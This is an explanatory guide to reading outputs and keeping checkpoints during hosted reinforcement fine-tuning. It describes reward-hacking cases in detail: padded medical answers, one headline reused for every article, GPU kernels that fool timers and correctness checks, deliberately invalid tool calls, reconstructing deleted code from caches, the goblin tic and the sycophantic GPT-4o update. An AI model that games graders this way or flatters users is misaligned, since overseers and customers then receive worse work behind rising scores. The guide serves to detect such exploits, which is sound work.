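# Reading Sampled Outputs and Comparing Checkpoints During Hosted Reinforcement Fine-Tuning

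## How hosted reinforcement fine-tuning works and why people read the outputs

Reinforcement fine-tuning is further training in which a language model generates answers, a grader scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The grader may be a string check, a program, or a second language model with marking instructions. In hosted reinforcement fine-tuning, a provider such as OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon runs the training on its own computers, and the customer supplies the prompts and the grader. The training pushes the model towards whatever earns a high score, whether or not the customer would call it good work. The score can therefore rise while the work gets worse, and the most direct way to find out is for a person to read the outputs.

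OpenAI is closing its own service. It stopped admitting organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026, and active existing customers can create jobs only until 6 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning will probably end there sooner, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model OpenAI supports for the method. Microsoft offers the method on the same model and will keep training open to existing customers until at least 16 April 2027. The two services share most of their grader types and their main metric names, so OpenAI's documentation is still useful for understanding both.

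### The training loop

*Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's customer guide, describes a cycle of sampling, grading and updating. The customer uploads a file whose rows each hold a prompt and any extra fields the grader needs, such as a reference answer. At each training step, the platform takes a batch of prompts and runs the model several times on each. A rollout is one complete attempt at a prompt, including any tool calls. The grader gives each rollout a numerical reward, usually between 0 and 1. The platform then applies a policy-gradient update, which adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring rollouts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

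Reinforcement fine-tuning depends on differences between rollouts' scores. If all rollouts earn the minimum score, or all earn the maximum, the update has no basis for favouring one over another, and OpenAI warns that the method will not help the model in either case.

At intervals the platform also runs the model on a validation set of prompts that the customer kept out of training, and the same grader scores these outputs. At each validation step OpenAI saves a checkpoint, which is a usable copy of the model. It keeps the three checkpoints with the highest mean validation reward. The cycle continues until the training data run out or the customer stops the job.

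The guide prints the metrics from step 10 of a real 20-step job. The step took roughly twelve minutes, and the mean reward was 0.42 on the training prompts and 0.68 on the validation set. The token counts imply about 500 training rollouts in that step, compared with 20 validation outputs. At that rate the whole job would produce some 10,000 training rollouts, which a customer who watches only the reward curve would see as 20 averages.

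### What the customer controls and what the provider controls

The customer chooses the prompts, the validation set, the grader, the output format and any tools the model may call. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* also lists settings for how often validation runs, how many samples it uses, how much computing power goes into exploring different answers, and how much the model reasons. If the customer leaves a setting on automatic, the service uses a rule of thumb to pick a value based on the training data.

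The provider decides which models customers may train, how the sampling and updates work, and how much of the output customers can see. It also runs some checks. OpenAI screens the training and test files, then tests the finished model in 13 safety categories, such as harassment, self-harm instructions and sexual content, and blocks deployment if too many examples fail in any one category. None of these tests measures whether the model does the customer's task properly. A model that has learned to cheat its grader in some harmless-looking way could pass all 13, so the customer has to look for such cheating.

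### A security questionnaire with an invented clause

OpenAI's guide works through one example in full. A fictional company, Copernicus, wants a model to answer questions about its security, such as whether it has a dedicated security team. The model must return two fields. The first, `compliant`, should be "yes", "no" or "needs review". The second, `explanation`, gives a brief reason drawn from the company's internal security policy.

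Each field earns half the reward:

reward = 0.5 × compliant + 0.5 × explanation

A string check compares the label with a reference label and returns 1 or 0. A language model (GPT-4o) compares the explanation with a reference explanation and the text of the policy, and returns a score from 0 to 1. Under its instructions, an explanation that is mostly correct but has minor omissions should get 0.75, and one that hallucinates policy details should get 0. The policy text is in the grader's prompt, but the sample training rows contain only the question, so the model in training has to explain a document that those rows don't include.

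A hypothetical exploit, which OpenAI does not report, could arise if the grader failed to apply its own rule against invented details. For example, one question could be whether Copernicus enforces multi-factor authentication internally. The correct label is "yes", because the policy mentions multi-factor security. One rollout explains, correctly but vaguely, that the company uses multi-factor authentication. The grader gives the explanation 0.75 for lack of detail, and the total reward is 0.875. Another rollout explains that clause 4.2 of the policy requires multi-factor authentication for all staff, but the policy has headings and no numbered clauses. The grader still gives this explanation 1.0 because it agrees with the reference and sounds precise, so the total reward is 1.0.

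The difference is only 0.125, but the update still makes the second rollout more likely, and later updates will do the same for similar rollouts. After enough steps the model might cite a clause in every explanation, and this could go unnoticed until a prospective client asks to see clause 4.2.

### Exploits, overfitting and grader bugs

The invented clause is an exploit, a way of earning high reward without doing the intended task. Learning an exploit is called reward hacking. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) defines it with two quantities, a proxy reward that the training maximises and a true reward that measures the real task and is often unavailable. In the questionnaire, the proxy is the half-and-half formula. The true reward is closer to whether a Copernicus security officer would sign the answer, and nobody has a program that computes that.

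Model graders are one weak point, but the same paper notes that loopholes also arise naturally when a task has few possible answers, and `compliant` has three. A model that always answered "yes" would match four of the six sample rows in OpenAI's guide without applying the policy.

Overfitting is a different failure, in which a model learns its training prompts too specifically and does worse on new ones. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* gives the usual symptom as training rewards increasing while validation rewards decrease. An overfitted questionnaire model would do well on the question about the security team, which is in the training file, but badly on the question about encryption at rest, which is not in the file.

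A plain grader bug produces wrong scores without the model having to learn to exploit it. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a string check that under-rewards a correct tool call because the model submitted `1` where the reference had `1.0`. If a Python grader crashes on an answer, the answer gets 0. Microsoft (2026) warns that a job can fail silently or produce wrong scores if the grader refers to a field that is missing from the data file. Customers can catch many such bugs before training by running the grader on a few answers whose correct scores they already know. A bug that gives undeserved marks, however, becomes an exploit once the model learns to trigger it.

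To detect exploits, OpenAI suggests comparing the model grader's scores with those of human experts, because a model that has hacked its grader scores highly with the grader and poorly with the experts. For this test, someone has to read the outputs and judge them independently of the grader.

### Why validation reward cannot expose an exploit

The validation set does not reveal exploits of the grader, because the same grader scores it. Since the model never trains on the validation set, a gap between training reward and validation reward shows how well the model's behaviour carries over to unfamiliar prompts. An exploit creates a gap between the reward and the actual quality of the work, which neither average measures. If the questionnaire grader accepts invented clauses on training questions, it will also accept them on validation questions, and both curves will rise together.

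Microsoft tells customers that a significant divergence between training and validation rewards may be a sign of reward hacking. This can be true when the exploit depends on something found only in the training rows, such as a hint that gives away the answer. But it is dangerous to assume that a model isn't reward hacking just because both rewards rise together.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides good experimental evidence of this. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model graded each answer by deciding which criteria it met. Every 25 iterations, the researchers scored answers to 300 held-out questions per subject twice, once with the training grader and once with a panel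 of three stronger models not used in training.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, reward on the held-out questions rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Among the criteria that the grader had only just started to credit, the share that the whole panel rejected grew over the run from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training grader's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint in every run, so a customer who chose a checkpoint by that score would have picked one well past its best.

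The panel consists of language models, and the researchers do not treat it as ground truth. They also chose GPT-4o-mini as the grader because it was weak, though OpenAI lists it among the models that customers may use as graders. A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, did much better. Its scores stayed close to the panel's, and the share of rejected credits showed no upward trend. This suggests that a better grader is worth paying for, but the stronger grader did not solve the problem. Judges who used the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges who worked without the rubric preferred the original. Factual correctness was among the things that had declined, and a second grader using the same rubric would have missed the decline.

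Customers also can't easily predict when reward hacking will start. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with several kinds of grader bias. Biases towards particular wording and self-praise led to reward hacking on both datasets, while a bias about tone had no such effect on one dataset and a bias about format had none on the other. The step at which hacking began varied substantially. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues more generally that the usual training curves don't show the decline, which stays invisible until someone runs a separate evaluation outside the training loop. Reading outputs is the simplest evaluation of that kind.

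### What the providers advise

Both OpenAI and Microsoft tell customers to read the model's outputs. OpenAI warns that a high validation reward may reflect overfitting or reward hacking, and asks customers to inspect the model's behaviour on a representative set of prompts before they deploy it. It recommends looking closely at outputs from the final step and comparing them with earlier ones. Microsoft advises starting sooner, by inspecting outputs as well as metrics throughout training. The first warning sign it gives is that scores improve while the outputs get visibly worse, a problem customers can't detect from the scores alone.

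People start reading outputs early partly to save money. In the Microsoft blog post *What’s New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning*, GinaLee (2025) explains that customers could previously evaluate a run only after it had finished, so a badly chosen grader or reward hacking could waste a lot of time and budget. Microsoft responded by showing prompts, responses and grades at each checkpoint while the job is still running.

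To follow this advice, a customer first has to obtain the outputs and choose a sample small enough to read. They then judge each output against the task itself, without looking at the grader's score. For the questionnaire, that means opening the policy and looking for clause 4.2. Next, they compare checkpoints to see when a fault appeared and whether it is spreading. Finally, they act on what they find by repairing the grader, going back to an earlier checkpoint or stopping the run.

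## Exploits that people found by reading outputs

Most published accounts of reward hacking come from companies and researchers who ran their own training. The clearest account from a hosted service comes from OpenAI, which found an exploit while preparing a tutorial for its customers. Some people noticed the exploits below by reading outputs after a suspicious jump in the score, others heard complaints from users, and one company relied mainly on monitoring software. None of the accounts shows that reading outputs was the only way to find an exploit.

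### Medical answers padded with treatment plans

For OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), the company used its own hosted service to train o4-mini on 100 medical questions. Each question described a patient, and the model had to name the most likely outcome or finding in exactly one phrase, with no explanation. OpenAI first tried a grader that compared the wording of the answer with a reference answer, but the reward stayed flat. It then switched to GPT-4.1 as the grader, with these instructions for awarding points:

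| How the answer compares with the reference | Points |
|---|---|
| Exact match in wording | +0.15 |
| Clinical synonym | +0.35 |
| Same disease family | +0.35 |
| Some terms in common | +0.15 |
| Completely unrelated | −0.10 |

An answer could collect points on several rows, up to a maximum of 1.0, and no row took points away for extra material.

Scores rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, without any improvement in clinical accuracy. The model had started to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. When the reference answer was "aspirin", the model answered with chewable aspirin, a dose and a second drug. When the reference answer was to continue heparin, a blood thinner, the model added another blood thinner, a minimum number of days and a target for the patient's blood tests. A longer answer has more chances of containing the reference answer, but the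 task was to pick one thing, even if a doctor might well approve of the full plan.

Anyone could see the padding by comparing one of these answers with the instruction to give a single phrase. OpenAI doesn't report who noticed it, or how. To test whether the grader ranked better answers higher, OpenAI used another of its models, o3, instead of the human experts it recommends to customers.

OpenAI then rewrote the grader's instructions, using padded answers from the spoiled run to design and test the new version. GPT-4.1 now placed each answer on one of six levels of clinical similarity, which determined 90% of the score before a small deduction for missing critical terms. The other 10% depended on how many characters had to change to turn the answer into the reference, so padding lowered it. Because that part is so small, most of the protection still depends on GPT-4.1 placing padded answers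 on a lower level.

After training with the new grader, the model averaged about 0.72 on 100 test questions, compared with 0.67 for the original o4-mini. The two graders use different scales, but a gain of five points is probably closer to what the training could achieve than a jump of 20 or 30. However, the five-point figure comes from the grader used in training, and OpenAI gives no independent measure of accuracy.

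### One headline for every article

Two of the best examples come from OpenPipe, a company that maintains open-source reinforcement learning software and ran the training in both cases itself. In *How to Train Your Agent*, Corbitt (2025) describes training a model to write titles for posts on Hacker News, a technology forum where readers vote for posts they like. The grader was a reward model he had trained on existing articles and their vote counts.

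For about the first thousand steps, the reward rose and the titles improved. Corbitt, a regular user of the forum, read several and thought they were good. When the reward jumped around step 1,200, he looked at the outputs again and found that the model was ignoring the articles and giving every one the same title, "Google lays off 80% of workforce".

Corbitt concedes that a post with this title would probably get a lot of votes, but the reward did not require the title to match the article. The title looks ordinary on its own, so a reader needs to see the article, or a couple of other outputs, to notice anything wrong. Corbitt fixed the problem by adding a language model as a second grader, which checked whether the article supported everything in the title. He reports that this worked well.

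His other example involves Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. The model made no progress until about step 40, when the reward rose sharply and the engineer in charge announced that they had solved the game. When they read the answers, they found that the model was putting all 16 words in every group. The program that checked the answers gave this a perfect score because it never counted the words in each group. Corbitt doesn't describe the fix, but a check on group size is simple to add.

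In both cases the reward curve looked like success. The sudden jump led people to read the outputs, and a handful was enough to explain it.

### GPU kernels that beat the clock

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), and faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. In each of the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark, a model is given a working program and must write a faster one that produces the same output. The evaluation code compares the two programs' outputs and measures how long the new kernel takes.

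Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, ran reinforcement learning on these tasks with speedup as the reward. In an early version, 82 of the 250 generated kernels exploited a flaw in the timer, and the measured overall speedup was 18 times. A GPU can work through several queues of operations, called streams, at once. KernelBench timed only the main stream, and the generated code moved work to other streams, so the clock stopped while the calculation was still running. The researchers changed the timer to wait for every stream to finish.

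GitHub users spotted another exploit, in which some generated code returned an object that looked like the result of a matrix multiplication but contained only the two matrices. The multiplication ran when the correctness check read the values, after the timer had stopped. The researchers then accepted only ordinary PyTorch arrays backed by real memory. They also found code that made the task smaller than specified, and code that stored earlier results and returned them again.

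Li and colleagues warn that detecting such exploits often requires careful human inspection. They don't say how they first found the stream exploit. An expert could notice the extra streams by reading the code, but programmers also use streams for legitimate reasons, so confirming the exploit required timing the kernels again with a corrected clock. The researchers then automated some of the inspection by having a second model examine the code whenever the reward jumped, alongside the three most similar cases from a database of known exploits. Their final system achieved a mean speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42.

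Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had a more public version of this problem in February 2025. In its AI CUDA Engineer, a language model kept producing variations on the best kernels so far, a form of evolutionary optimisation rather than reinforcement learning. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outsiders could not verify these speedups, and the company then admitted that its system might still cheat, according to the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

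Accounts differ slightly on how the exploit was found. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, writes that a Twitter user "examined" the kernels. In a statement reposted on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* page, Sakana thanks readers such as main_horse for testing them, which suggests that they ran the code as well as reading it. According to the statement, a memory exploit in the evaluation code let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), presents a stricter benchmark and gives examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

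Some kernel exploits take much less expertise to recognise. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, in *KernelBench v0.1*, lists kernels that the model writes but never calls. *Kevin* (2025), another self-run reinforcement learning project, found that a small model often copied the original PyTorch program instead of writing a kernel. The model could not write correct kernels, so the copies were probably the only outputs that earned any reward, and training made them more common. The researchers moved to a stronger model, but it sped up only the easy operations and left the hard ones in PyTorch. They finally gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. A hosted customer whose model rarely succeeds at the start should therefore begin reading outputs early, because exploits may earn most of the reward.

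### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published accounts of several exploits from training its coding model, Composer. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor designed and ran the training itself, using infrastructure from the hosting company Fireworks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains one stage in which the reward came from how real users responded to the model's work.

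At first, Cursor discarded any rollout in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. An invalid call could therefore never lower the reward, and Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail the task. Cursor fixed this by counting those rollouts as failures. Someone reading a raw rollout could easily mistake an invalid call for incompetence. It looks like an exploit only when the invalid calls cluster on difficult tasks.

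Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Many of these questions may have been reasonable, and Cursor wants its model to ask about ambiguous requests. The change showed up in the share of responses that contained an edit, which would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues say they caught it "through monitoring" and don't mention anyone reading the conversations.

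Software also found the two exploits described in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, in this case what Cursor calls agentic monitoring tools. For some training tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a codebase and rewarded the model for rebuilding it so that the tests passed. In one rollout, the model recovered the signature of a deleted function from a leftover type-checker cache. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. A person probably couldn't have recognised either exploit from the finished code. They could have recognised it in the record of the model's actions, but rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

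Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the reward comes from real users, who complain when they don't get what they need. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Hosted reinforcement fine-tuning usually works from a fixed file of prompts, with no users to complain until after deployment, so the customer's own readers have to catch the cheating.

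### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces this habit to a reward in the company's internal reinforcement learning. The reward was meant to encourage the playful style of "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. The team found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. No falling evaluation score or spike in a training metric had pointed to the problem, and the increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

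Staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare how the Nerdy reward scored training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward tended to favour outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, where goblin mentions increased at nearly the same relative rate.

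OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees noticed its frequent mentions of goblins as soon as they started testing it in Codex. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them.

People suspected a problem in this case, and most of the evidence came from counting words. The counts still needed some interpretation, because whether a word is a tic depends on its context. Investigators identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but found that most of the frogs were legitimate. One goblin in one answer is harmless, so a reader who judged each output separately would have had little reason to object.

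### The GPT-4o update that felt slightly off

Noticing a problem doesn't help if the people making the decision trust the metrics more. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and started to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

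OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI was training its own model with a mixture of rewards rather than a customer's single grader. But any grader based on approval can have the same weakness as the ratings, because people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right.

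Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this version felt slightly off. But OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against these results and released the update.

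Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, considers this the biggest mistake in the episode, and OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong call. But the testers hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and it is hard to delay a release over a vague feeling. Testers would have had a stronger case if they could have pointed to several conversations in which the model endorsed a bad idea, so it is useful to record specific outputs along with general impressions.

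Early usage and user feedback over the following weekend confirmed that the model was sycophantic. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since promised to add evaluations for sycophancy and to block releases based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good.

### Visible signs that the cases share

Several signs recur across these otherwise very different tasks, and most of them are visible without specialist knowledge:

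- Different prompts get the same answer, or the same odd phrase keeps turning up. The Google headline is the extreme case and the goblins are the mild one. A reader has to see several outputs together to notice either.
- The answer covers every possibility when the task was to choose. The medical model listed whole treatment plans, and the Connections model put every word in every group.
- The output breaks a plain instruction and still scores well, as the medical answers did when they ran past one phrase.
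- The answer doesn't depend on the material it is supposed to be about. The headline would have fitted any article equally badly.
- The model avoids the hard part of the task by copying the original program, making a broken tool call or asking a question it doesn't need to ask.
- In code or tool calls, some of the work concerns the test rather than the task. Examples are code that moves calculations out of the timer's view, and searches through leftover files for a deleted answer.

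Reward jumped suddenly with the headline and Connections exploits, and rose by a large amount with the medical and kernel ones. A sudden jump is a good reason to start reading outputs at once, though it can also mean that the model has learned something useful. In Corbitt's email-assistant project, accuracy rose sharply early on, which he attributes to the model working out the basics, such as how to call its tools. Mentions of goblins became more frequent without any spike.

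Published cases probably make exploits look easier to spot than they are. People can only write about exploits that someone has noticed, and speakers and companies prefer examples that an audience will grasp quickly. Corbitt introduces his as "kind of a fun thing to talk about". OpenAI's medical case appeared in a tutorial, where an obvious exploit is more useful than an obscure one. Hosted customers have little reason to publish their failures.

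Systematic checks can find exploits that a person skimming outputs might miss. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports on GPU kernels that AI agents wrote for a benchmark, outside any reinforcement fine-tuning. Its automated checks, some of which used a language model to examine the code, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required and convert the result back to the expected format. The results were still accurate enough to pass validation. The checks may also have missed exploits that their designers hadn't thought of.

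## Getting the outputs from a hosted service

A customer can get outputs from a hosted run in two ways. The provider may show them on a dashboard or provide them as a downloadable file, or the customer's own grader may save a copy of each output it receives for scoring. Some services let customers read every training rollout, while others show only validation outputs, or no text at all until the job ends.

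### What each service shows

When a customer started a reinforcement fine-tuning job, OpenAI created a matching evaluation in Evals, its product for testing models. Each validation step added a run containing the prompts, the model's outputs and the grader's outputs. OpenAI describes nothing similar for training rollouts. In the 20-step job whose metrics OpenAI published, the customer could have read the 20 validation outputs from step 10, but not the roughly 500 training rollouts from that step.

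Microsoft does nearly the same thing. It creates an evaluation for each job and links to it from Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. A customer who plans to read outputs should set the interval between validation runs (`eval_interval`) and the number of samples (`eval_samples`) by hand, because a long interval leaves long stretches of training with no outputs to read. Frequent validation slows the job, though. In OpenAI's example, validation took 102 of the step's 732 seconds.

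Fireworks gives much wider access. According to Fireworks AI's *Monitor Training*, customers can open a table of all the rollouts for a step, with the prompt, the model's messages, the score and the reason for any failure. Clicking a row shows the full response, the token counts, the temperature setting, any tool calls and any reasoning from the grader. Customers can also download a trace of each rollout, or export the rollout data as a spreadsheet or JSON file. Fireworks suggests checking a handful of random rollouts every few epochs (passes through the training data).

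Fireworks drops a prompt from the update if all its rollouts earn the same score, but its dashboard doesn't show how many prompts have been dropped. These would include any prompt on which every rollout uses the same exploit and earns full marks, so the number is worth estimating from the downloaded traces.

Amazon offers several versions of reinforcement fine-tuning, and none of its guides describes a screen for reading rollouts during training. For Bedrock, its managed model service, AWS tells customers to track average rewards and their distribution. *Monitoring RFT training* covers Amazon's own Nova models on SageMaker, a more configurable machine-learning platform, while the feature was in beta. Customers could see reward metrics in MLflow, an experiment-tracking tool, including the percentages of responses with high, medium and low rewards. AWS advises them to compare training and validation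 rewards, but the same guide lists validation sets as unsupported during training, so customers had to run separate evaluation jobs to get validation outputs.

With Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, the customer instead writes the training loop and the service supplies the computing power. In Snowflake's *Tinker RL Fine-Tuning on GSM8K Math*, the grading function and settings are in the customer's own notebook, which generates four rollouts on each of 100 maths problems per batch and trains on ten batches. All 4,000 rollouts therefore pass through code that the customer controls, but saving them requires an extra line of code.

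| Service | Outputs on display | Attached to each output | How long they last | Can the customer's grader log them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (now ended) | Validation outputs, at each validation step | Prompt and grader's output | Until Evals closed, due 30 November 2026 | No |
| Microsoft Foundry | Validation outputs, at each evaluation run | Prompt and grade | Not stated in its guide | Only with a grader type in private preview |
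| Fireworks | All rollouts, at each step | Prompt, score, tool calls, any reasoning from the grader | Not stated in its guide, but customers can export them | Yes, if the grader runs on the customer's server |
| Amazon Bedrock | None described | – | As long as the customer keeps its own log | Yes, with a Lambda function |
| SageMaker (Nova) | None described during training | – | As long as the customer keeps its own log | Yes, with a Lambda function |
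| Tinker | Everything the customer's code records | Whatever the code records | As long as the customer keeps it | Yes |

### What happened to OpenAI's service

Reinforcement fine-tuning at OpenAI has effectively ended. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and on 2 July it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It shut down o4-mini on 23 October as planned, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), and by mid-November it had removed the model from its list of upcoming shutdowns.

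Active existing customers can still create other kinds of fine-tuning job until 6 January 2027, but without o4-mini they have no model left to train with reinforcement fine-tuning. Fine-tuned versions of o4-mini had the same shutdown date as the original, so a customer who kept three checkpoints from an old job can't generate new outputs from them unless OpenAI has agreed to provide dedicated capacity. OpenAI says this may be possible in some cases.

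Customers had slightly longer to export their saved outputs. OpenAI scheduled Evals to become read-only on 31 October and close on 30 November. Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026), published the day before the closure, still gave 30 November as the final date. Customers who hadn't exported their runs by then should assume they have lost them.

Some customers found the export confusing. In OpenAI's *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its developer forum, one user looked for a button that would turn an evaluation into a working configuration for Promptfoo, the tool OpenAI recommends as a replacement. The user could find only a JSONL file, a plain text format with one record per line. A reply explained that this file holds the results of a completed run, not the instructions for repeating it. The JSONL file is therefore the right one for anyone who only wants to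 read old outputs.

Customers who saved their outputs may want to score them again with the original grader, perhaps to test whether it gives the same score twice. They have little time left to do this through OpenAI, which plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. GPT-4o grades explanations in the security questionnaire, and GPT-4.1 graded the padded medical answers.

### Why a good checkpoint may not survive

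Reading outputs is most useful if the customer can go back to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared. OpenAI made this harder by keeping only the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward. If the grader rewarded an exploit, using it raised that reward, so the checkpoints that used it most were the most likely to be kept.

Suppose the questionnaire model trains for 20 steps, with validation every two steps. By step 8 it gives honest answers and earns 0.74. It then begins to invent clause numbers, and the reward rises:

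| Step | Validation reward | Invents clauses? | Three best checkpoints so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | No | 2, 4, 6 |
| 8 | 0.74 | No | 4, 6, 8 |
| 10 | 0.79 | Sometimes | 6, 8, 10 |
| 12 | 0.84 | Often | 8, 10, 12 |
| 14 | 0.88 | Nearly always | 10, 12, 14 |

At step 14, the last checkpoint that doesn't invent clauses drops out of the top three. Steps in OpenAI's example job took about twelve minutes each, so the customer would have a little over an hour after step 8 to read some outputs, notice the invented clauses and intervene. A customer who left the job running overnight would find that all three remaining checkpoints invent clauses.

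This could easily have happened in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. If they had kept only the three checkpoints that the training grader scored highest, they would probably have lost the step-200 checkpoint, which did best on a separate benchmark.

Customers could get around this by pausing the job. OpenAI then took a snapshot of the model at the current step, whatever its score, and put it through the usual safety screening. After that, the customer could use the snapshot like any other fine-tuned model and resume training from the same point. These snapshots seem to have been exempt from the top-three rule, because OpenAI treats them as ordinary fine-tuned models, though it doesn't say so explicitly. Pausing was also cheap, because OpenAI didn't charge for time spent in queues or on safety tests.

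It is hard to know when to pause because nobody can tell in advance which step will be the last good one. A sensible routine is to pause whenever a reader has read the latest outputs and is happy with them. In the example, pausing at step 8 would have saved the honest model before the reward showed any sign of trouble.

The other services have different rules:

- Microsoft automatically pauses a job when training and grading have cost $5,000 in total. The customer can deploy the most recent checkpoint or resume, but after resuming there is no further cost limit. This protects the budget and only saves a good checkpoint by luck.
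- Fireworks AI saves checkpoints automatically during training. A customer who cancels a job can deploy the last one but can't resume the job, and has to start a new one from the checkpoint instead. The command for cancelling from a terminal is `delete`, so it would be prudent to export the rollouts first.
- On Bedrock, the customer can stop a job at a chosen checkpoint.
- For Nova models on SageMaker, AWS explains how to find the checkpoint after training completes, and lets customers use it as the starting point for more training. A customer who wants intermediate checkpoints could therefore run several short jobs in a row. The result may not be identical to one long job, because settings such as the learning-rate schedule may start again each time.

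### Logging outputs from the customer's own grader

If a service shows few or no outputs, the grader is the best place to collect them, because every rollout has to pass through it. This works if the customer controls the system the grader runs on and the grader can write to permanent storage.

In Bedrock, for example, the customer can supply the reward function as code in AWS Lambda, which runs short programs on demand. Bedrock sends the model's responses to the function, which returns the scores. The function can also write a record of each response to Lambda's ordinary log, which AWS stores in the customer's account. A useful record contains the prompt, the complete output, the reward, the score for each part of the reward, the time, and an identifier for the row in the data file.

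The training step is harder to record. If the service doesn't send a step number to the grader, the customer can usually work it out afterwards by comparing timestamps in the log with those of the training metrics. If the service passes extra fields to the grader, the customer can also label each row as training or validation data so that the two kinds of output can be told apart in the log.

Logging everything makes sense because text takes up little space. For Nova models, AWS recommends a batch size of 256, with eight responses per prompt and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. If the batch size refers to prompts, each step produces 2,048 responses, which would take up at most 67 megabytes at about four characters per token.

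Logging shouldn't interfere with the scoring, though. AWS wants reward functions to finish within seconds and make few calls to outside services, so writing to the local log is better than sending each record to a remote database. An error in the logging code should never stop the function from returning a score, because the failure would then affect the model's training.

On other services, or with other types of grader, this method isn't available:

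- OpenAI ran customers' Python graders on its own machines, and Microsoft still does. Microsoft's version has no network access and returns only a number, so the text can't get out.
- When the grader is a language model that the provider runs, the customer has no code in which to put a log. This applies to model graders at Microsoft and to Bedrock's built-in model judge. On Bedrock, the customer could instead write a Lambda function that calls a language model and logs both the output and the verdict, but this would be slower.
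- AWS's *RFT*, which covers the serverless version of SageMaker, lists three preset reward functions for tasks with verifiable answers, and five preset templates for model judges. These also leave the customer nowhere to add a log.

Microsoft is testing an endpoint grader, which sends outputs to a web address for scoring. A customer who ran the server at that address could log every output. But the feature is in private preview, and Microsoft hasn't published the details of how to use it.

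Customers who can't log the text may still be able to count something in it. Both OpenAI and Microsoft let customers combine several graders in a formula, and one of them can have a weight of zero. For the questionnaire, a short Python grader could return 1 if the explanation cites a numbered clause and 0 if it doesn't:

reward = 0.5 × compliant + 0.5 × explanation + 0 × numbered_clause

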